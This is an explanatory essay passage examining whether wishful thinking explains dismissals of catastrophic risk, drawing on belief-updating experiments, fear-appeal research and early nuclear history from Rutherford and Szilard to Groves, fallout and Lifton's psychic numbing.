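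The value of k matters most for disputes about catastrophe. A woman whose house stands on a flood plain could lose it if she underestimates the risk, so her k is high. At k = 200 she believes the risk is 9.5%, which is nearly right. Her k for nuclear war is very low, because hardly anything she does will change whether it happens. At k = 10 or less she believes the risk is zero, and being wrong does her almost no harm. On this account, we should most expect wishful belief about a danger that threatens everyone and that no one person can prevent.

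This argument favours people who issue warnings less than it may appear to. If people lose little by being wrong, they also lose little by exaggerating a danger. Someone who wants the danger to be real has, in effect, a negative D and will overestimate the risk for the same reason that others underestimate it.

The model also predicts that wishful thinkers will respond to evidence. At k = 20, if new findings raise the true estimate from 10% to 20%, the person's belief rises from 5% to 15%. The person believes the risk is zero only if the true estimate is 5% or less. Someone whose belief doesn't change at all when strong new evidence arrives must be doing something else, such as distrusting the source.

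### Can people choose what to believe?

The greatest weakness of such models is that people do not seem able to choose their beliefs. Someone who thinks a risk is 10% cannot decide to think it is 5%, even for a large reward. Brunnermeier and Parker reply that the process is "hard-wired and subconscious", and that people don't know their beliefs may be biased. But some part of the mind would still have to know the true risk to work out how far to depart from it, which is the same problem as Cohen's paradox about "I didn't know".

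*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) describes more ordinary ways in which people could arrive at comforting beliefs. They can avoid bad news, explain it away or forget it. They can also act as if all were well and then treat their own behaviour as evidence, like a sick person who exercises hard to prove that nothing is wrong. In each case, people need only influence the information that produces a belief, without choosing the belief itself. The result would be much rougher than the formula suggests, because a person may fail to forget the news or may come across it again.

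The worked example also leaves out the influence people have on one another, although Roland Bénabou has modelled groups whose members reinforce one another's delusions. It ignores people who prefer to expect the worst so that they will not be disappointed. And it treats fear only as a harm, when fear also makes people look out for danger. About two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues led some of a national sample of 973 Americans to feel afraid and others to feel angry about terrorism. In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), they reported that the frightened people gave higher estimates of the risk than the angry ones. Fear can therefore make a danger seem either larger or smaller, and experiments are needed to find out which.

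### Experiments with the threat of a shock or a loss

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a threat can produce wishful thinking. In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam had one wrist connected to a machine that gave mild electric shocks. They saw a striped pattern for about a seventh of a second and had to say whether it leaned left or right. In some rounds a left-leaning pattern meant a one-in-three chance of a shock within eight seconds, and in others a right-leaning pattern did. Their answers did not affect whether the shock came, and they could win money by answering accurately, so the only possible benefit of a wrong answer was feeling calmer for a few seconds.

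Participants were right 72.3% of the time when the pattern was harmless and 68.6% of the time when it threatened a shock. Three further experiments, with 1,054 people online, replaced the shock with a possible loss of money. The gaps in accuracy in those experiments were about 17, 4 and 8 percentage points. Averaged over all participants in the four experiments, accuracy was 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones.

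Because the researchers changed which pattern carried the threat, they could separate wishes from expectations better than a survey can. The same person saw the same kinds of pattern in both conditions, and only what the pattern meant for them differed. The researchers also had a model very close to the worked example above, with dread on one side and the cost of error on the other, and they tested what it predicts:

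| Wishful thinking should | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Increase when the evidence is harder to read | It did, in all four experiments. |
| Increase when the threatened outcome is worse | Raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but had no clear effect on their wishful thinking. |
| Decrease when accuracy pays more | Bonuses up to 200 times larger made no clear difference in the first three experiments. In the fourth they helped only some people. |

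In the fourth experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, so they could count them. Among those who said they sometimes counted, a larger bonus reduced wishful thinking. The few who always counted were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never counted, and showed little wishful thinking whatever the bonus. The researchers concluded that people do not weigh the advantages and drawbacks of deceiving themselves. People seem to lean automatically towards the comforting answer, as far as the evidence allows.

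This weakens the argument that people are prone to wishful belief whenever being wrong has few consequences for them. Higher stakes did not in themselves make people more realistic, so low stakes may not make them less so. The stakes mattered when they led people to look harder at the evidence. A citizen who can do nothing about nuclear war may still be prone to wishful belief, but this is more likely to be because she has little reason to study the subject, and so the evidence remains unclear to her.

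Earlier laboratory studies had often failed to find wishful thinking, but Engelmann and colleagues point out that nearly all of them offered prizes and involved no threat. They tested whether this mattered in a fifth experiment, with 600 people. Half started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a certain pattern appeared, while the other half started with nothing and gained 50p each time. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. The first group showed wishful thinking of about 14 percentage points, while the second leaned about 5 points towards pessimism. Threats therefore seem to bias perception more than prizes do, at least in tasks like these.

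Participants also differed in how prone they were to wishful thinking. Their wishful thinking in half of the rounds had a correlation of about 0.5 with their wishful thinking in the other half, and some consistently leaned towards the unwelcome answer. So even if people deny frightening things on average, a particular sceptic may not be doing so.

In *Making the future too bright* (2024), a press release from the University of Amsterdam, the researchers suggest that uncertainty also makes people too hopeful about climate change. The experiments cannot show this, because they tested what people saw in a brief flash or a field of dots, with no experts to trust or distrust and no arguments to assess. The effect was also modest. Participants still recognised a threatening pattern about seven times in ten, and in the shock experiment, where half the patterns were threatening, their average confidence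 that they had seen a threatening one was 48.6%. A bias of that size could sway someone who was undecided, but it could not by itself explain why one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% and another at almost nothing.

### Do people learn less from bad news?

A better known line of research examines how people respond to statistics about their own future. For *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011), Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan scanned the brains of 19 volunteers as they estimated their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as Alzheimer's disease or robbery. After each estimate, the volunteers saw the average probability for people like them, and later they estimated again. They moved further towards the average when it was better than they had expected than when it was worse. Many writers on optimism treat this difference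 as the basic mechanism that keeps people optimistic about the future.

Punit Shah and his colleagues objected in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the method can make an unbiased person look biased. Suppose a woman thinks that 40% of people get a certain disease and that her own risk is 20%, because she has never smoked. She then learns that the true average is 30%. This is good news, because the disease is rarer than she thought, and she should lower her estimate. If not smoking still cuts her odds by the same proportion, her new estimate should be about 14%. But the original analysis would class the 30% figure as bad news, because it is higher than her 20%, and would count her lower estimate as a failure to learn from it.

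Shah and colleagues also tried the method with pleasant events and found the opposite pattern. People revised their estimates more after bad news than after good, which a wish for a happy future would not explain. *Optimism where there is none* (2022), by Jason Burton and colleagues, found the same lopsided learning about events that were neither good nor bad. If the pattern appears even where people have no wish either way, the method may be producing it.

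Sharot and others have answered each of these points:

- **The definition of good news.** Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, had already found that the bias in estimates of people's own risk remained when they changed the definition of desirable news.
- **Unbiased learners.** *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (2017) compared real participants with simulated ones who followed the version of Bayes' rule that Shah and colleagues had used. Only the real participants favoured good news.
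- **Pleasant events.** Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, found the bias for both pleasant and unpleasant events.
- **Neutral events.** *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023) tried to repeat Burton and colleagues' result and failed.

The results for pleasant events are inconsistent. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (2022) notes that the study with the opposite pattern included very likely events, such as going to one's favourite restaurant, and used made-up probabilities that participants may not have believed. Another study found a bias for unpleasant events but none for pleasant ones. People probably learn somewhat less from bad news than from good news about their own future, but the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. Much of the defence of this finding comes from the researchers whose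 work was criticised.

In their 2014 study, Garrett and Sharot also asked people about risks to the population as a whole. Participants again seemed to favour good news, but this time their prior beliefs could explain it. This result gets less attention, but it is the most relevant to catastrophic risk, because a forecast of nuclear war or an AI disaster is much closer to a statement about the whole population than to one about a person's own chance of getting cancer. Someone who thinks "it won't happen to me" can agree that it will happen to others, and that kind of optimism does not help much with a danger that would kill everybody. So the evidence for asymmetric learning is strongest for personal risks and weak for catastrophic ones.

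Cass Sunstein and his colleagues directly tested beliefs about a global risk in *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change* (2016). They gave people new estimates of future warming that were either better or worse than those they had heard before. People who doubted human-caused climate change changed their beliefs more after the good news, while those who firmly believed in it changed theirs more after the bad news. Each group gave more weight to news that fitted its existing view, which could come from political loyalty or from different prior beliefs. A wish for safety alone does not explain this result, because it should have led both groups to favour the good news.

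### Not wanting to know

People can also protect themselves from bad news by avoiding it. The standard example is Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, and a simple test can show whether they do. Bénabou and Tirole note that many people at risk refuse the test, even when it is free and anonymous. The 2013 study they draw on, by Emily Oster and her colleagues, found that untested people were optimistic about their health. Engelmann and colleagues observe that such field evidence cannot show whether wishful thinking produced the optimism or whether people avoided the test to escape anxiety.

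In *Fantasy and Dread* (2016), Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff let people pay to avoid being tested for two types of herpes virus. Participants were three times as likely to avoid the test for the type they feared more. By contrast, larger losses had no clear effect on what Engelmann and colleagues' participants thought they saw. Dread may therefore influence whether people look at evidence more than how they interpret it.

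People who stay silent about a catastrophic risk may not believe that it is small. A man who refuses a test for Huntington's disease need not believe that he is healthy. He may have good reasons to refuse, since there is no cure and the result could spoil the years in which he is well. Someone who skips every article about nuclear war may likewise think that war is quite likely and see no use in dwelling on it. We can learn little from such avoidance about the people who read the articles and say that the warnings are wrong.

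### Do frightening messages backfire?

If fear can make people think that a danger is small, a more frightening warning might convince fewer people. *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), by the communication researcher Kim Witte, explains when this should happen. In her account, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them, and they ignore it if it seems trivial or remote. If it frightens them, they ask whether anything would work against it and whether they could do it. Those who think they can act try to control the danger, while the rest try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or turning against whoever raised it.

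Witte's account and the economic models both predict more denial when people feel powerless, but for different reasons. In the economic models, a powerless person loses little by being wrong about the danger. In Witte's account, frightened people need to relieve their fear, and if they cannot reduce the danger, they can still deny it. Her account also implies that anyone who frightens people about a danger should tell them what they can do about it.

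The largest review of the evidence is *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues (2015), which combined 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. Most of the messages concerned health. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which means that an average person who received one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was about 0.43 when the message also said that people could do something about the danger, and 0.21 when it did not. Tannenbaum and her colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

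So Witte was right that it helps to tell people what to do, but the review does not support the prediction that fear without a remedy makes matters worse. A narrower review, *Threatening communication* (2013) by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, partly conflicts with this. It included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond to it and that measured actual behaviour. Few studies qualified, and in those a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. Neither review provides good evidence that frightening messages generally produce denial.

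Both reviews deal mainly with dangers that the person at risk can do something about, such as smoking and infection. Most people have little influence over a global catastrophe, and Witte would expect frightening warnings to backfire in that situation. The reviews also measured changes in attitudes and habits, which don't necessarily show how large people think a danger is, since a person can keep smoking while fully accepting that it kills.

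*Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), the study that people most often cite as evidence of a backfire, does measure belief. In it, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued that dire messages about global warming threaten the comforting belief that the world is just, because they describe innocent people, including children, suffering. They asked 97 students at Berkeley to read an article that ended either with terrible consequences or with hopeful remarks about technical solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after the dire ending. The hopeful ending made students less sceptical, however strongly they held that belief. In a second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that described the world as either just or unjust, then watched alarming videos about climate change. Those given the just-world sentences ended up more sceptical and less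 willing to reduce their emissions than those given the unjust-world sentences.

These are small samples for conclusions that depend on comparing subgroups. With 97 students split between two articles and holding a range of beliefs about justice, a few unusual people could change the result. The articles differed in tone, but also only one offered solutions. The students may therefore have been responding to the lack of a remedy, as Witte would predict, rather than to the threat to their idea of justice. Or they may have found the dire article exaggerated and so trusted it less, which would be an honest judgment of its reliability.

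Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding, in *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), found that good news about progress in cutting emissions weakened people's motivation to do more, because it made the risk seem smaller and less distressing. Relaxing after hearing that a problem is getting better is not denial, but campaigners who choose hopeful messages to avoid a backfire from frightening ones could still lose support.

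In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and many colleagues published a much larger test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They tried 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One, which presented facts about climate change in a "doom and gloom" style, increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. None of the interventions changed belief in climate change by much. The largest increase, 2.3%, came from making climate change seem closer to people's own lives.

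The researchers also gave participants a dull screening task in which their work paid for real trees to be planted. None of the interventions led people to do more of it, and the gloomy messages led them to do less. Witte's theory could explain that pattern if frightened people shared the news to relieve their feelings, then gave up on a problem that seemed too large for them. But the task took more time and effort than sharing a post, so the frightened participants may only have been less patient.

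## Were early warnings about nuclear weapons dismissed because they were unwelcome?

Experiments can help separate wishes from expectations, but their participants do not have to decide whether to build a bomb. The scientists and officials who dealt with the first nuclear weapons did face such decisions, and some left letters, notebooks and transcripts of telephone calls. These papers sometimes show whether a person who played down a danger believed what he was saying.

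### Rutherford and "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Twelve years later atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the remark now looks like a great scientist's failure of foresight.

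How wrong Rutherford was depends on his exact wording, which varies between reports. In the version in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), he spoke only of "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. But in A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, he said that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough to give it commercial value.

The narrower claim was correct. In 1932 John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, had built a machine that fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit for very small amounts of energy), but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the machine would use about six million times as much energy as it released.

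Physicists had known for three decades that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy. Since 1932 they had also known about the neutron, which can enter a nucleus easily because it has no electric charge. But in every reaction they had seen, nuclei gave off only small particles. Badash and colleagues argue that no scientist was prepared to believe a heavy atom could break into large pieces, which is what happens in fission. Leading physicists made very different forecasts from the same incomplete knowledge:

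| | Forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Millikan, after 1927 | People will never do enormous damage with atomic energy. | Only heavy elements release energy when they disintegrate, and they are rare. |
| Albert Einstein, 1934 | Trying to release the energy is fruitless. | Particles hit nuclei too seldom. |
| Lev Landau, 1934 | It will be possible if someone finds the right reaction. | A neutron might set off a reaction that releases more neutrons. |
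| Frédéric Joliot-Curie, 1935 | Scientists will learn to cause explosive chain reactions. | Physics has been advancing ever faster. |
| Niels Bohr, 1936 | The goal seems more remote as knowledge grows. | Even blowing a whole nucleus apart would not yield usable energy. |

Millikan is the most likely of these to have believed what he wanted to. He was convinced that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork", and he was defending science against critics, including a bishop who had half-jokingly suggested that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years. But good measurements also supported his view. He went wrong by ignoring fusion, in which light elements release energy by joining together, and by forgetting that even 1% of the earth's crust is a lot of material.

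Fear explains Rutherford's remark less well, because he was mostly rejecting good news. After Cockcroft and Walton's experiment, newspapers had promised boundless energy and an end to tedious manual work. His remark may instead have been strategic denial. According to *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, the historian John Jenkin thinks that Rutherford foresaw a dreadful new weapon and played down atomic energy to delay it.

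There is some evidence that Rutherford played down atomic energy in public to hide the route to a bomb. In 1916 he said he hoped nobody would learn to release this energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, that work on nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence. But in a public lecture in January 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce them without using much energy. He is unlikely to have said this in public if he was trying to hide the route to a bomb. A simpler explanation is that he gave his honest opinion of the known methods and revised it a little when a better one appeared.

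### Szilard's search for a chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech. The year before, he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. He recalls in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) that, as he crossed a street, he realized that a large enough lump of an element that released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one could sustain a chain reaction. If each new neutron split another nucleus, the number of splits would double at every step, and about 80 steps would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

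Szilard could not say which element would do this. He brought Rutherford a different scheme, based on protons and lithium, and told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office. The scheme was impractical, and Rutherford knew how rarely such particles hit their targets. Other British physicists were no keener. Szilard then placed his hopes in beryllium, because a wrong published figure for the mass of helium made the beryllium nucleus seem heavy enough to break apart. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise £2,000 for a systematic search of the elements.

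Szilard took the danger seriously enough to patent the idea in 1934 and assign the patent to the British Admiralty, which could keep it secret. But his next candidate, indium, also failed, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element, which meant that the uranium nucleus had split. On 26 January 1939 Szilard cabled London to cancel his letter.

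Szilard himself had given up on the idea of a nuclear chain reaction just before the discovery that proved him right. People who rejected it in the 1930s may have lacked imagination, but they cannot have been in denial, because they did not yet have good reason to believe it.

Most physicists changed their minds quickly once they had the evidence for fission. Bohr struck his forehead and said they had all been fools. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer gave a colleague a mistaken proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the bursts of energy on an oscilloscope. Within minutes he was suggesting that the process would release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

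### Fermi's ten per cent

In early 1939, physicists did not yet know whether fission released enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. Szilard thought it very probably released some, and he wanted physicists to keep the subject secret from Germany. He asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to put this to Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!"

Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", he said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

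Szilard's view of the odds was probably less sceptical than Fermi's, but Rabi's objection accepts Fermi's figure. It concerns what a 10% risk requires people to do. Suppose that secrecy has a cost C and would prevent a loss L if a chain reaction turns out to be possible, which has probability p. Secrecy is then worthwhile if:

p × L > C

If the probability is 10%, secrecy is justified when the possible loss is more than ten times the harm secrecy does. Two physicists who agree on the 10% can therefore disagree about secrecy if one thinks the loss would be five times that harm and the other thinks it would be a thousand times. Fermi set a high value on science's tradition of open publication, while Szilard was worried about Hitler getting an atomic bomb. Szilard said they both wanted to be "conservative", but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming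 the worst and taking precautions.

Fermi did not act as if he were avoiding an unwelcome truth. He had thought of the chain reaction independently and had already discussed it at a meeting in Washington. He set up his own experiment to look for the neutrons, and in March 1939 he described the possibilities to the US Navy. The success of the bomb also doesn't prove that his 10% estimate was bad, because events correctly given a 10% chance still happen about one time in ten.

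Szilard told the story long afterwards, and it reflects well on him. But a notebook from the time confirms that others at Columbia shared his concern. The physicist John Dunning wrote on 27 January that his group had agreed to keep its results "rigorously quiet" because of what atomic energy would mean internationally.

Victor Weisskopf later wrote that many physicists had hoped fission would release too few neutrons for a chain reaction. Physicists who hoped for this still made the measurements, and in March 1939 experiments at Columbia and in Paris found about two or more neutrons per fission. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US Department of Energy, Szilard had little doubt on the night of the Columbia experiment that the world was "headed for grief".

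Doubts about a bomb lasted longer, and they too depended on numbers. In April 1939 Bohr said that separating enough of the rare form of uranium would take "the entire efforts of a country". The American project eventually cost two billion dollars, so he was not far wrong. British officials were close to dropping the subject when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in the spring of 1940 that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of this uranium rather than tons. Their result revived British and American work. If officials had doubted the bomb mainly because it was too horrible to contemplate, a calculation showing that it could be smaller and more practical should not have persuaded them.

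### General Groves and radiation sickness

General Leslie Groves, the military head of the American bomb project, had much more to gain from a comforting answer. After the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, doctors there saw people with minor injuries lose their hair, bleed internally and die. On 23 August Howard Blakeslee, the science editor of the Associated Press, suggested that radiation had probably killed them. He added that American laboratories had known about such effects before the war.

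The historian Sean Malloy searched the project's papers and found that Blakeslee was largely right. Scientists understood by 1940 that fission would produce deadly radiation, and some evidence suggested that they might be able to use it as a weapon before they could build a bomb. During the war the project's researchers studied radiation's effects on animals and people. Yet Malloy concludes in *A Very Pleasant Way to Die* (2012) that President Truman and his closest advisers on the bomb knew almost nothing about this when they decided to use the bomb. Truman's ignorance was probably genuine, and it arose partly because he and his advisers were short of time and partly because the project's managers, especially Groves, limited who could know what.

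Two days after Blakeslee's article, Groves telephoned Charles Rea, a surgeon who ran the hospital at one of the project's sites and had no expertise in radiation. Groves wanted him to confirm that the reports were propaganda. Rea agreed and attributed the deaths to "good old thermal burns". According to the transcript, Groves also said that the Japanese were trying to create sympathy, and that Blakeslee's claim about American laboratories "is what hurts us".

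Groves had some honest reasons to doubt the reports. They came from an enemy that had only just stopped fighting, and some were false. According to some stories, residual radiation, which remains more than a minute after a bomb explodes, would leave the two cities uninhabitable for as long as 70 years. Groves sent survey teams to Japan, and they correctly rejected those stories. But they also confirmed that initial radiation, which a bomb gives off within a minute of exploding, had caused the delayed sickness.

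Groves's conduct in August 1945 suggests motivated reasoning as well as public relations. He sought reassurance from a surgeon who knew little about radiation instead of asking the project's own radiation specialists. Yet he also needed accurate information, because American troops were about to enter the bombed cities. A message of 12 August told General MacArthur, the American commander, that scientists would go in with the first troops to protect them from any toxic effects, although there was "no reason to believe" that such effects existed. The scientists also had to send Groves material to counter what his office called "Japanese horror stories".

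In November he testified to a Senate committee. By then, Malloy argues, he could no longer plausibly deny that radiation had killed people after a delay, so he changed his approach. He told the senators that the bombs had left no residual radiation and that few people had died from radiation alone. He also said that, as he understood it from the doctors, radiation was "a very pleasant way to die", but the hospital reports described vomiting, fever and haemorrhage.

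This is harder to see as self-deception, because Groves now had his own teams' findings. Slate's *Oppenheimer* (2023), an article about newly released documents, calls his claim a lie and reports that Oppenheimer and other project scientists kept quiet. The documents came from the National Security Archive, a private research organisation, whose summary describes the project's leaders as "confounded" by Japanese reports of radiation deaths. Confusion explains what Groves said in August better than what he said in November. He may have believed the reassurance at first and kept giving it after he had good reason not to.

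### Fallout in the 1950s

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over American nuclear weapons in 1947, faced a similar problem with fallout, the radioactive debris that falls to earth after a nuclear explosion. On 1 March 1954 it tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*.

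Ten days later the commission announced that the exposed islanders had no burns and were well. This may have been an honest mistake, because the burns that many of them developed appeared soon after the announcement. But on 31 March the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told reporters that the islanders seemed well and happy, and that the fishermen's skin injuries were probably caused by chemicals in the coral dust, not radioactivity. The commission waited until February 1955 to reveal that fallout from the test had dangerously contaminated about 7,000 square miles.

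Officials also had reasons to reassure the public whether or not they believed what they were saying. They wanted to continue testing, which they believed was necessary for the country's defence. According to the diary of Strauss's predecessor, Gordon Dean, President Eisenhower suggested in 1953 that the public be kept confused about the difference between fission and fusion, which is evidence of deliberate policy. Scientists could still say in good faith that worldwide fallout added little to natural radiation, because nobody then knew how much harm very small doses did. That uncertainty does not excuse the reassurances about the islanders and the fishermen, whose doses were large.

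### Why war planners left out fire

For more than half a century, American planners also left fire out of their estimates of what nuclear weapons would do. They counted only damage from blast, even though the bombs dropped on Japan had caused enormous fires. A single 300-kiloton weapon exploded over the Pentagon could set fire to some 45 to 60 square miles, according to Atomic Archive's 2005 review of *Whole World on Fire*. The omission alone does not show that the planners ignored fire because they could not bear to think about burning cities.

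In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the political sociologist Lynn Eden argued that American nuclear planners left fire damage out of their calculations because of their routines. Every organisation, in her account, has settled ideas about what counts as a problem and how to solve it, which she called an "organisational frame". The planners had learned to think about bombing in terms of blast, so they funded research on blast and based their calculations on it. As their knowledge of blast improved, fire seemed less predictable by comparison, and this became a reason to keep leaving it out. Analysts in such a system could omit fire without being afraid of the answer, since a young analyst might use the blast tables simply because the office had no others.

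Leaving out fire would also have led planners to underestimate the damage each weapon did, and so to think they needed more weapons. An air force that wanted a larger arsenal might welcome that underestimate, and so might an official who wanted nuclear war to seem less terrible. The omission by itself is therefore poor evidence of either motive.

Some specialists rejected Eden's account. The Physics Today reviewer of *Whole World on Fire* thought she was accusing the government of deliberately ignoring fire and offering only a supposed conspiracy as the explanation. The reviewer suggested that newcomers to a sensitive field often "discover" something specialists already know, then assume that someone has hidden it. That criticism addresses a claim about intention, whereas the summary of the book from CISAC, the Stanford centre where Eden worked, presents the omission as an organisational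 puzzle.

The best way to test Eden's explanation would be to compare the United States with other countries. British and Soviet planners had as much reason to dread nuclear fire as the Americans did, but had different experiences of bombing. If they included fire in their estimates, habit would explain the American omission better than dread. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden agreed that comparison was perhaps the most important extension of her work. She had asked historians about Britain and retired generals about Russia, but she had not searched the British archives, and the generals' accounts became less clear when she asked for details.

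### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists gave a much more careful hearing to the warning that a nuclear reaction might spread and destroy the earth. The idea was old. In 1903 Rutherford had playfully suggested that the right detonator might set off a wave of disintegration that would turn the whole earth into gas. In 1922 Francis Aston, who measured the masses of atoms, mentioned the possibility that all the water on earth might explode at once. He called it too remote to take seriously, and compared people who wanted to suppress such research to apelike ancestors who objected to cooked food.

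Rutherford reassured a friend that if such a disaster were possible, it would already have happened on "this ancient planet". This argument is sensible for natural processes but unreliable when people create new conditions. In 1939 Frisch reasoned similarly that because uranium deposits still existed, fission must release too few neutrons for a chain reaction. But a reactor contains purified materials in a careful arrangement, and Fermi had one working by the end of 1942.

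That summer Edward Teller, then working with Oppenheimer on the theory of the bomb, asked whether an explosion might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Each fusion would release energy and heat the air around it, and the reaction might then spread through the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen. In a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in detail. Very hot air also loses energy as radiation, so the reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the air loses it. They calculated:

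safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

A safety factor above 1 means that the reaction dies out. The lowest calculated value was about 1.6, at temperatures far higher than the bombs then under consideration could produce. The calculation also used a nitrogen fusion rate much higher than seemed likely.

The bomb's designers needed a reassuring answer, because the opposite one would have ended the project. Anyone looking for motives could therefore dismiss their result. But they wrote down their assumptions so that other physicists could check them, and they chose assumptions that made the danger look worse, which is the reverse of what people usually do when they want a particular conclusion.

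A careful calculation can still be wrong. The designers of the bomb tested at Bikini in 1954 underestimated its power because they overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The report on the atmosphere itself recommended more work, because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor. Physicists could reasonably trust its conclusion but had less reason to treat a factor of 1.6 as a large margin.

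### Which warnings do people remember?

Campaigners who warn about AI still tell the story of Szilard and Fermi. One example is If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, which retells the exchange about the remote possibility. It is a good story partly because everyone knows that Szilard turned out to be right. Many other predictions about the atom have few readers today because nothing came of them. In May 1939, for example, a *New York Times* reporter wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles wide. The early years of nuclear physics supply examples of every combination:

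| | The prediction came true | The prediction did not come true |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists or officials dismissed it | A chain reaction could release atomic energy. | An experiment could detonate all the water on earth. |
| Scientists or officials acted on it | An atomic bomb could destroy a whole port. | Germany might build an atomic bomb first. |

The prediction about a port comes from the letter that Szilard and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Roosevelt then set up a committee on uranium. Fear of a German bomb drove much of the work that followed. Badash and colleagues think this fear was fully justified at the time, although the physicists overrated German science and industry. So both warnings and doubts can be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong.

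The story in the top left of the table is not enough to show that experts usually dismiss true warnings, or that resistance to a warning is a sign that it is right. To find out how often experts dismiss true warnings, a researcher would have to list all the warnings made in a period before looking at how they turned out. Newspapers and scientific journals from 1903 to 1939 would be a good place to start. The researcher would also have to record how the experts explained their doubts at the time, because a good argument that turned out to be wrong can easily look like an excuse afterwards.

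## Was public silence about nuclear war a symptom of denial?

The scientists and officials who worked on nuclear weapons left papers that help explain what they believed. Most other people left only their answers to pollsters, and seemed to do very little about a war that could kill them. In 1981 the American diplomat George Kennan wrote that the country had gone on piling up weapons "like the victims of some sort of hypnotism". In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer (1984) thought this description fitted the years from 1963 to the late 1970s, but not the whole period since Hiroshima.

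The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had already attributed the public's silence to psychic numbing, a loss of feeling in the face of mass death. This became the best-known explanation.

### From Hiroshima to everyone else

Lifton began his research in Hiroshima in 1962. *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"* reports that he was struck that nobody had attempted a comprehensive psychological study of what had happened there in the seventeen years since. He interviewed survivors and concluded in *Death in Life* (1968) that shutting off their feelings during the disaster had protected them. A person who felt nothing could half believe that the deaths were not happening and avoid feeling completely helpless.

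Lifton then applied the idea to people who had never been near a nuclear explosion. In Boyer's account, people can bear the thought of their own death because they expect something of themselves to live on, such as their children, their work or the natural world, which Lifton called "symbolic immortality". A nuclear war could destroy all of these. Unable to face that loss, people push away what they know about the weapons and numb their feelings enough to carry on as usual. The fear persists, and Lifton suspected that it influenced things as different as short-lived relationships and the revival of the occult.

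Numbing in this sense is not quite denial. Lifton said in an interview for Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* that the response to nuclear weapons "can no longer be pure denial", because some part of each person recognises that a nuclear holocaust is possible. Numbing is closest to what Stanley Cohen called implicatory denial.

The argument is weakest where it moves from survivors to the public. An interviewer can ask a survivor how their feelings changed on the day of the bombing. An American who has never felt much about nuclear war has no such change to describe, so an observer needs another way to judge how much that person would feel if they were not numb. Lifton's standard was partly moral. He said in the same interview that people need "a certain amount of nuclear fear", given how real the danger is. That is reasonable, but a person can feel less fear than they should without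 suppressing any.

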